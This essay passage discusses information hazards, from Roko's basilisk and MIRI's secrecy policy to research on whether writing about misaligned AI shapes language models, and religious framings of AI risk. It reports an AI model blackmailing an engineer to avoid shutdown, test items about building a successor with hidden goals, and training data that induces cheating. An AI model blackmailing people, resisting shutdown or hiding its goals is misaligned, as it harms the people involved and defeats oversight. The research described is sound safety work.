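Another commenter under Bensinger's post wondered whether, for each person like Roko, 99 others had thought of something dangerous and kept it to themselves. Their restraint may achieve very little. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

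Suppose that publishing an idea would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If each person has a 5% chance of misjudging this, the chance of publication is about 40% for ten people and about 92% for fifty. To bring the risk for a group of ten down to 5%, each member would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

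In the example, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or especially careless. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the case of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

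Before Roko's post, Yudkowsky and others at SIAI already knew of similar ideas and had kept quiet about them on the forum, but only one person had to post such an idea for it to become public.

The obvious remedy is for people to talk to each other before acting. If they still disagree, they can vote and accept the result while keeping their own opinions, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". If even a private discussion would spread the secret too far, a person can imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and go ahead only if most of them would probably approve. People can also require a higher estimated value before they act. In one version of the model, where a typical error in judging the value of an action is 1, a person alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

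The unilateralist's curse also affects people who can block an action. If any one of ten moderators can delete a post, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless one dangerous, a harmless post will be deleted about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate such vetoes with the Norse god Baldr, who had to stay in the underworld because a single giantess refused to weep for him. Roko published his post on LessWrong in 2010 on his own judgement, and Yudkowsky's opinion alone was enough to delete it. The errors of several moderators therefore did not add up, but nobody could outvote Yudkowsky either.

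*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that people use the theory to discourage others from acting, even though society already has many ways to punish dissent. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. In an earlier draft of their paper on the theory, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that it seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures.

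One commenter on that post noted that the theory assumes everyone is acting for the common good, which seems to be its weak point. Many of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. Another commenter pointed out that if most of a population takes its opinions from one guru, a majority vote mainly counts the guru's opinion many times over. LessWrong had some of this problem, since several members said they trusted Yudkowsky's judgement above their own. Someone unsure whether to publish something should therefore ask people who think independently and have nothing to lose if it comes out.

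### Frightening a reader or arming one

People use "information hazard" for both frightening ideas and the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, but the two call for different precautions. A frightening idea hurts the person who reads it, so a warning lets people decide for themselves. LessWrong members proposed this in December 2010, when they suggested putting the basilisk into ROT13, a simple cipher that readers could choose to decode. A warning on instructions for a weapon protects nobody, because the reader is not the one in danger, and a good rebuttal would not stop the instructions from working.

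Total distress grows roughly in proportion to the number of readers, but with weapon instructions the main question is whether anyone at all will use them. If one reader in 100,000 would, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 1,000 readers, 9.5% with 10,000, and practically 100% with a million. Keeping the instructions from spreading therefore helps a great deal early on, but does little good once a million people have read them.

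Small obstacles can also help prevent the misuse of dangerous information. A commenter under Bensinger's post thought that "thick layers of tedium" protect most dangerous chemistry and biology. The commenter described a method on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook, in language that makes sense only to someone who has read the rest, and said that hardly anyone who gets that far wants to kill people. If that is right, a summary that points to the dangerous page can do harm without containing anything new, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

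Biologists have handled such risks fairly openly. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines the following February at a conference in Asilomar, California. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought might help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for this danger and take outside advice. In both cases people could see what the restriction was for and who had agreed to it.

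Yudkowsky treated the basilisk as dangerous to spread, more than as merely frightening, because he feared that a variant might give a future AI a reason to hurt people. But the harm that members reported was distress, and a warning and a clear rebuttal would have addressed that better than keeping the idea quiet.

### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in *2018 Update*. MIRI would keep most results inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

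The danger here was that a discovery meant to make AI safer might also help somebody build a more powerful one. Soares explained the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should tell everyone. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. Soares could not tell in advance which example MIRI's results would resemble, so he favoured delaying their release, possibly for a very long time.

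Soares's other reasons had less to do with danger. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas they might later have to suppress, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing up half-formed thoughts also took time, and few outsiders found them useful. Soares compared such notes to the physicist Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced electromagnetism to a few equations. These are sensible reasons for not publishing early drafts, but they would apply equally to harmless research.

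Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and people elsewhere might waste time repeating its work. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's progress overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who welcomed the policy as an experiment that would give other researchers data about its consequences. OpenAI also said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

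Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI had published some other work, including new mathematical models of agents, but it was still withholding most of its research.

The failure of MIRI's secret research is weak evidence against secrecy, since ambitious research usually fails. But if the theory was flawed, outsiders had no chance to point that out, and anyone who later tries a similar approach can't learn much from MIRI's attempt.

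### Who checks the secret?

Groups other than EAF also wrote their own rules. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, said it was drafting a policy to keep research private at first and ask outside researchers whether each piece should be published. It argued that spreading information is a "one-way street", because a group can later publish what it holds back now but can't withdraw what it has already published. This is a good reason to consult a few people privately first, which usually only delays publication. Asking outsiders also partly answers the objection that the censor is judging his own case.

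Without such a check, "infohazard" can become an excuse, as the former MIRI researcher found after she kept LaSota's secret. One critic argued that donors should not fund people just because they say they are doing good, and gave simpler reasons why an organisation might publish nothing: it might have produced nothing worth publishing, its members might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or it might be doing something bad. A LessWrong member who discussed this argument had mixed feelings about MIRI's policy but was not worried that MIRI would abuse it. In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum worried that independent safety researchers might be studying outdated systems because MIRI and OpenAI had become more secretive. A company also has commercial reasons for keeping its methods secret, and outsiders can't easily tell these from concern about safety.

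Donors were still complaining about the policy in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. One reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards, and thought this a poor basis for asking the public for money. He wanted a list of its projects and their costs. For any too dangerous to describe, he suggested giving the hours spent, the general type and whether the project was still going. MIRI's Duncan Sabien replied that the reader was overestimating the role of secrecy. MIRI had adopted closed research "years ago", he said, but it had other reasons for not publishing full lists, chiefly that it wanted freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. Sabien thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

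The reader's request was reasonable. Donors can judge whether an organisation spends its money well without learning how to build a dangerous machine, and disclosing how many hours a project took rarely endangers anyone.

By then MIRI depended much less on secrecy. In 2023 it had decided that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time, and it turned to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligence. In 2026 its Technical Governance Team published work on how to catch people secretly training AI systems during a pause, and a survey of how information might leak from a data centre and how to defend against it. Both might also help someone evade the controls, so MIRI presumably judged that they would help defenders more. That autumn MIRI was also giving away 1,000 electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning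 to the general public about superintelligence.

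## Can writing about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous?

In 2010, LessWrong's moderators had only human readers to worry about. Since then, AI companies have built language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training them on large amounts of text from the internet. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers and more than twenty years of forum posts about how a superintelligence might deceive its makers. Some researchers worry that AI will learn treachery from the writing of people who warn about it. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where "misalignment" means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend.

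### How a model could learn the part

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict how a piece of text will continue. To predict what a computer in a story will do next, it has to learn what such computers usually do. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, so the text it has to continue is now about an AI. If most of the AIs in its training text turned on their makers, a likely continuation is that this one does too. Post-training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers, should make that continuation rarer, but developers can't write an example for every situation the model will meet.

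The older fear on LessWrong was that an AI would work out for itself that power helps with almost any goal, which it could do without any stories about robots. But an AI that only imitates the power-seeking in such stories might behave in much the same way, and the two are hard to tell apart when a model has been trained on most of the internet.

In March 2024, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London got Claude to create a character of this kind, using a prompt that someone had posted on LessWrong. The prompt used typed stage directions to simulate whispering and asked Claude to write a story about its situation. Claude wrote about "Charlie", an AI that "longs to engage with humans more freely" while its company watches. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) traced the imagery in this and a later conversation to scripture, science fiction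 and little-known online communities. They could not inspect Claude's training data, so these origins are informed guesses. The prompt had also practically asked for such a story.

### A warning about warnings

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, thought it would be a "dark irony" if people created evil AI by worrying about it. In his 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, he asked researchers to measure this effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale. If the tests confirmed it, he wanted AI companies to act quickly.

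The most popular reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who published "AI 2027" a month later. He agreed with Turner's claims but wanted a prominent note saying that people had not been wrong to write about misalignment. "The point to intervene is in the AIs, not in the human discourse," he wrote. Turner first called this too much defensive writing, and said that only evidence could settle whether public discussion did harm. But he then added a note in which he told pessimists to keep sharing their opinions, since their silence would make little difference among the trillions of other words in the training data. Kokotajlo was relieved, because he expected people to use Turner's idea as an easy way to mock anyone worried about AI.

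Another member, Martin Randall, could hardly imagine a world in which such writing had been a mistake. He argued that if ordinary human text can't produce a misaligned AI, the writing did no harm. If it can, developers need to know, and somebody has to write about the danger to warn them. Silence would have been best only if human text were perfectly safe apart from the passages about misaligned AI, and works like *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already broken that silence. He was right that total silence was never possible, but the amount of such text might still matter.

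Turner himself remained cautious. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical".

### Four models with different reading

A proper test requires training models from scratch on different text, which is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models that are very small by current standards. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

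One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This took out about 9% of the text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. The other two models got ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, including imitation research papers, news articles and film summaries. In one model's documents, AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

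The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with one good and one bad option. A question based on "AI 2027" asks the model to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The machine-written documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles, podcasts and similar material. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about them, so that they could see whether the effect carried over. Before post-training, the models chose the bad option this often:

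| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad option 50% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than that. Adding millions of documents about bad AIs to the training text reduced its performance to chance on the situations those documents described, and had no effect on the textbook questions. This gives little support to the fear that a few more frightening stories will corrupt a model.

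The drop from 45% to 31% is better evidence, because it suggests that what people ordinarily write about AI makes a model's choices worse. It doesn't show that the warnings caused the effect, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, and the researchers did not test each kind separately.

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents described an AI that considers the harmful option and then rejects it, while the filtered model had seen almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Bostrom had suggested a similar remedy for human readers of dangerous half-truths. The comparison is limited because a model may copy a refusal without understanding the reasons for it.

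### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose badly on 34% of the article questions, against 9% for the one trained with good examples. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct a fault more easily if the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

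However, when the researchers added documents about bad AIs only towards the end of pretraining, the models stayed worse after post-training. Good examples also worked when they came late. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining chose badly 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such text without starting again. Adding the text lowered average scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

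These models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, so the experiment measured which options they chose in written questions. Each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, too long for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results varied by chance. They also left out the newer kinds of post-training that leading companies use. Readers on LessWrong suspected that much of the improvement came about because the documents resembled the questions, perhaps including the textbook questions.

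One early result has not held up. In a first draft, the researchers reported that further training on harmless quizzes and coding problems made their models drift back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. The pattern disappeared with roughly a hundred times as much of this training, and the researchers wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

### Claude and the blackmailed engineer

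Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, came to the question through a test in which Claude reads a fictional company's emails. It learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the test was unfamiliar to Claude, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI assistants, most likely through science fiction. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the test it acted on its own and used tools. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since post-training would have improved the character called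 Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI.

The researchers then trained models on machine-written stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, models trained on the constitution documents still behaved better than models without that training after both had been trained further. About 12,000 of the stories showed AIs with good "mental health", who set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

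These results show that stories can improve a model, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. To show that, the researchers would have had to remove the science fiction from the training data and train Claude again. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, which traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of blaming humanity at large. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic chose what to train Claude on, but Anthropic also admitted that its post-training had failed to discourage the blackmail.

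Kutasov and colleagues wrote a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, and these were a more efficient remedy than fiction. In a different set of experiments, training on about three million tokens of these conversations reduced average misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to around 3%. Training on examples in which the AI declined to misbehave had reduced it only to 15%.

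Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The scores for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mean less than they seem to, because Anthropic had trained both models on similar scenarios. It had not trained Opus 4.5 on such scenarios, and that model also scored zero.

### Removing the text

If frightening text does make models worse, developers could leave it out of the training data. Several LessWrong members objected that useful models need to know about the risks. Raemon, replying to Turner, wanted to use slightly superhuman AI to help make much more powerful AI safe, and did not see how it could help without knowing what might go wrong. He also expected a highly capable AI to rediscover deception by itself. Turner answered that this missed his point, because a model can know that deception exists without having learned to expect it of AIs.

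A reader of the pretraining study raised a subtler problem with filtering. If a model that has read nothing about cheating on tests discovers during training that cheating earns a reward, it can't tell that its developers regard this as an accident. It may therefore draw worse conclusions about how it should behave than a better-informed model would. The researchers agreed that filtering had drawbacks and did not expect to recommend it as a general policy, partly because a model that knew little about misalignment would give poor advice to governments and the public.

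Filters also miss some harmful data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Writers can help developers filter out a page by adding a long, unique code, often called a canary string, that marks the page for exclusion from training data. People who write tests for AI use these strings to keep the answers out of training data. One reader of Turner's post thought that people running websites that discuss misalignment had a duty to also block the programs that collect text for AI companies, though he admitted that no method was foolproof. A canary string works only if the developer searches for it, and people who quote or summarise the page rarely copy it. The string also makes the page easier to find for anyone who wants to collect such material, which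 Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

### Writing better stories

Others want to add to the training data instead. One grant programme gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 for about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. His project, Hyperstition, is named after a term for fictions that bring about what they describe. The researchers who ran the pretraining study tried some of its stories in an early experiment. The stories used an invented name for a kind of AI that always behaved well, and the researchers then told the model that it was that kind of AI. Its choices improved somewhat, but the shorter imitation articles worked better. One of the researchers called the stories beautiful, but guessed that they contained about a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave as the articles did.

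The idea has also reached people outside AI research. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) complains that people have told their machines thousands of scary stories, and wants to improve this "imagination diet".

Training models on stories about good AIs might make their flaws harder to notice. One LessWrong member thought it useful that current models turn cartoonishly villainous when their training goes wrong, because this is easy to spot. A model with a strong prior that AIs are decent might go wrong in one narrow respect and seem normal otherwise. The member still thought the research valuable, and nobody has yet shown that flaws are hidden in this way.

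### Should authors keep quiet?

Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, had answered this question before the pretraining study appeared, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group mainly argued that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like the Terminator. The group also discussed an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheated at its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but nearly every kind of post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

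The later results support much of this, since Anthropic's most efficient remedy was better post-training. But they also suggest that pretraining matters most in situations post-training has not covered, and an AI with new abilities will keep encountering those.

AI Futures Project also called anything it wrote "a drop in the ocean". The pretraining study gives a rough sense of scale. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens on bad AIs, as much text as some 40,000 books of 100,000 words each, and the rate of bad choices rose by six percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Leading companies train on far more text, so one author's silence would achieve almost nothing. If thousands of authors stayed silent, it might have some effect, but the public would know less about the risks.

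This differs greatly from the 2010 dispute. Roko's post could hurt only people who read it, and Yudkowsky had to guess how likely that was. A story that corrupted a model could hurt people who had never heard of it, but researchers can change the training text and measure the effect. Developers can also filter out the story, outweigh it with better examples or correct its effects afterwards, whereas a moderator had no such control over how a post affected a frightened reader.

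None of these experiments tested the basilisk itself. Models have presumably been trained on a good deal of text about it, and deleting Roko's original post would hardly change that.

Some LessWrong members think this line of research misses the real danger. One reader of the pretraining study argued that a capable AI with almost any goal would do better by taking power from humanity, whatever it had read, and that better stories would only hide the early signs. One of the researchers replied that removing stories about power-hungry AIs would help test this. If a model trained without them still tried to take power, imitation would be a much less likely explanation.

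## Why was the community likened to a religion, and what did ridicule cost AI risk research?

People compared Roko's argument to religion almost as soon as he posted it. Some LessWrong members said they had heard the same argument in Sunday school, with God as the being who punished people for their failings. Others recognised Pascal's wager, a famous argument for believing in God. Outsiders later extended the comparison from the post to the whole community, and critics were still using it in 2026 to dismiss people who worry about AI.

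### An anthropologist on LessWrong

The main academic study of the comparison is *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) by Beth Singler, an anthropologist of new religious movements. It appeared in the journal *Implicit Religion*, whose title refers to religious patterns in parts of life that people regard as secular. When Singler announced the study in *Don’t read this post* (Singler, 2016), she said she was interested in how rationalists draw the line between the religious and the secular, and in what it meant that they had produced something so like a theological argument. She said she would not debate whether Roko's argument was valid.

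Her sources were mostly online writing, including Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments on it between 2010 and 2014, the accounts on RationalWiki and in Slate, and threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, such as "Slaying the Basilisk with Sitizens Mirror". Such material can show how people talk about an idea, but not how many believe it.

Singler's central claim is that LessWrong members' expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes is an example of implicit religion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats this as significant because members said they wanted to perfect human rationality and contrasted it with religion, which they derided. The basilisk episode certainly resembles religion. Roko's AI judges the dead, brings them back as simulations and sends some of them to hell. Yudkowsky closed the subject with a notice ending in "KILLTHREAD", a moderator's command from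 the old SL4 mailing list, and an anthropologist would almost certainly see this as a taboo.

But some of the resemblance to religion comes from Singler's wording. In her 2016 summary, she writes that the AI is "often known as the 'Singularity'" and describes it as hypothetical but inevitable. LessWrong members usually used "singularity" to mean an event, and Yudkowsky thought a good superintelligence was far from inevitable. Calling the AI by the event's name makes it sound more like a deity than it did to most members.

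### How far Pascal's wager fits

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal treated belief in God as a bet. In the version people usually compare with the basilisk, the outcomes are:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe** | Eternal happiness | A few pleasures given up |
| **Don't believe** | Hell | A few pleasures kept |

According to Pascal's wager, if eternal happiness has infinite value, then any nonzero probability that God exists gives belief an infinite expected value. The few pleasures a believer gives up can't outweigh that, so one should believe, however unlikely God seems. *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, published on The Last Word on Nothing, asks whether the basilisk is the same wager "for the Soylent set", a reference to a meal-replacement drink popular with programmers.

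Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk both appeal to self-interest, and both use an enormous stake to make up for a small probability. But Roko's AI, unlike Pascal's God, will exist only if people build it. Suppose that a person loses 10 units by helping to build it and 100 if punished for not helping. If so many others are helping that the AI has a 30% chance of existing, a person who refuses can expect to lose 30, so helping is the better bet. If so few are helping that the chance is 2%, a person who refuses can expect to lose only 2, so refusing is better. Leaving aside any good the AI might do, everyone is better off if everyone refuses.

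Roko wanted something like this second outcome, since he was asking SIAI not to build an AI of that kind. Pascal's bettors can't agree to prevent God, so presenting the basilisk as Pascal's wager with a computer leaves out the choice Roko recommended. Singler reports that some members dismissed the argument as a way of encouraging donations to MIRI, which was the opposite of Roko's stated aim.

The comparison to Pascal's wager works better as a criticism of Roko's reasoning. Philosophers have long objected that Pascal ignored rival gods who might punish people for believing in his. Yudkowsky raised the same kind of objection about an opposing AI, and Roko later accepted it in part.

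### Machines with the attributes of God

Singler later studied how the wider public talks about AI. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), she collected 181 tweets containing that phrase, sent between September 2014 and October 2019. In the most popular one, a Twitter executive quoted a Lyft driver who had had a good day and felt the algorithm had blessed him with work. Only seven tweets in the same period said that the algorithm had cursed someone.

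Many of the 181 were jokes, but Singler thinks jokes can help an idea gain acceptance. She had previously studied people who gave their religion as "Jedi" on the British census, some in protest at the question, and found that the more people talked about Jediism, the more legitimate it seemed. The basilisk also spread largely through jokes, though the 2016 survey gives little sign that many people came to believe in it.

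Singler is open about how small her samples are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (Singler and Cotter, 2020), an interview for a religious studies podcast, she said that three of the tweets referred to her own remarks. She also recalled scientists asking what she could show by talking to "like five people". She replied that she looks for moments when religion and AI are clearly entangled. Such moments show that the entanglement exists, but a critic who wants to describe a whole community also needs to know how typical they are.

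To explain why AI attracts religious language, Singler draws on the religion scholar Randall Reed, who observed that people often give an imagined superintelligence three traditional attributes of God: omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence. The traditional God is also perfectly good, but AI safety researchers doubt that a superintelligence would be. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Roko's AI is an unusual case because its aims are good but its methods are monstrous. Theologians have long faced a similar problem in explaining how a loving God could send anyone to hell.

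Some futurists had rejected the comparison years before Roko wrote. Yudkowsky's early work described a "Sysop" (systems operator), a superintelligence that would look after the world much as an administrator looks after a computer network. In 2002 Mitchell Howe, another futurist, told people who thought this sounded like God that a Sysop would not expect worship or "adherence to any specific lifestyle", had not created the universe, would take orders from mortals and might never exist.

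These are good reasons for not calling the Sysop a god, but they apply less well to Roko's AI. It demands a way of life, since it expects people who know about existential risk to give away all their disposable income, and it doesn't take orders from the people it punishes. This may be why the basilisk attracted many more religious comparisons than the friendly AI that SIAI hoped to build.

Singler also warns against the simple theory that AI fills a space left by God. The theory assumes that religion fades as societies modernise, which many scholars dispute, and it treats religion as only a response to need. Some AI enthusiasts are openly religious. Singler describes the Turing Church, a movement that hopes people in the far future will use technology to resurrect the dead. One of its founders says it aims, among other things, to "hack religion".

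Of the LessWrong readers who answered a question about their religious views in 2016, 84% had none, but only 30% came from families without a religion. These figures are consistent with Singler's view that even aggressive atheists borrow from the religious culture around them when they imagine a powerful mind, but can't show that Roko came up with his AI this way.

Singler's later research on LessWrong was about anxiety. The anthropologist Mary Douglas had explained ideas of pollution by describing dirt as "matter out of place", and Singler suggested that AI frightens people as "mind out of place", because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. The basilisk is also out of place in time, since its mind belongs to the future but seems to act on the present. This explanation doesn't require frightened readers to be religious, and it applies equally well to people who tweeted in alarm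 at a video of a jumping robot.

Singler also noted that effective altruists can pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective causes until they retire, and compared this to a tithe. The two are similar, but the pledge is little evidence of belief, because a person can give a tenth of their salary for malaria nets without expecting anything from a superintelligence.

### An apocalypse without a heaven

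Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made a broader argument in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), popular writing about AI takes its structure from Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. These writers separate mind from body and feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly and die. They look forward to a glorious new world of computation that people will enter by uploading their minds into machines.

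Some of them keep the two stages of the Book of Revelation, in which Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a New Jerusalem. In their version, machines first produce a paradise on Earth and then replace biological life.

Geraci was writing about the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and his description fits them better than it fits Yudkowsky. Believers in Revelation are certain that good will win, and Kurzweil expects exponential progress in computing to carry humanity to a better state. Yudkowsky shared some of those hopes, but by 2022 he expected superintelligence to kill everyone.

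The historian Thomas Moynihan makes a similar distinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He argues that a religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while human extinction ends morality and leaves an indifferent universe. The idea that humanity might die out is modern, and people who speak of an "AI apocalypse" blur the difference.

Moynihan nevertheless finds older parallels to AI debates than most critics do. Medieval theologians worried about a God with unlimited power, and distinguished what God could do from what he had chosen to do. Researchers now make a similar distinction between what a superintelligence could do and what it would do if it shared human values. Moynihan also sees a religious hope in the belief that a well-designed AI will give final answers to all of humanity's problems. This is a fair warning about CEV, because although Yudkowsky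 meant CEV to avoid fixing today's values for ever, he still counted on humanity's wishes converging.

### Does a religious shape make a claim false?

Historians had a version of this argument long before it was applied to AI. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a disguised form of Christian hope for the end of history, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, based on people's experience of discovery and invention. In his view, Christianity had taught people to expect an answer about where history was going, and when its own answer failed to arrive, they stretched the idea of progress to supply one.

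Moynihan prefers Blumenberg's account, which suggests that an idea that resembles a religious one may be basically sound but exaggerated in places, so people should examine the exaggerations without rejecting the idea. He considers the risks from AI "very real". He has some stake in that conclusion as a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, but he also says he may have stretched such ideas too far himself in a book about human extinction.

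Resembling religion counts against a prediction only if false predictions resemble religion more often than true ones do. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of false predictions of catastrophe look religious, compared with 40% of true ones. Noticing the resemblance should move their odds from 1:9 to 1:18, a probability of about 5%. But any accurate warning that a machine could kill everyone would have to mention a very powerful being and the end of the world. If true and false warnings look equally religious, the resemblance shouldn't change the estimate.

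*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper on the EA Forum, makes a more careful version of the criticism. It compares predictions of disaster by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and suggests that religious stories may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to rank AI too high among the threats to humanity, particularly relative to climate change. Readers can test this claim of bias by examining the reasons Ord gives for his estimate. Including climate scientists is useful because they also warn of catastrophe and ask people to change how they live, yet few academics would reject their findings for that reason.

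### Eugenics, prophets and salesmen

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group the rationalists with six other movements under the name TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as explaining why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

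Gebru and Torres trace that ambition to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI, and that these builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm. They urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, so that people can test whether the systems are safe.

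This charge is much more serious than that of resembling a religion, and someone could accept parts of it without accepting the historical argument. But the acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building it. On whether to build it, Yudkowsky is closer to Gebru and Torres than to Kurzweil.

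Torres has also called the belief in a coming age of intelligence a "secular religion" invented by atheists whose lives lacked meaning. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, replies to both charges in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). She points out that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and that statistics developed alongside it. Many respectable things have some connection with eugenics, so the connection alone can't discredit any one of them.

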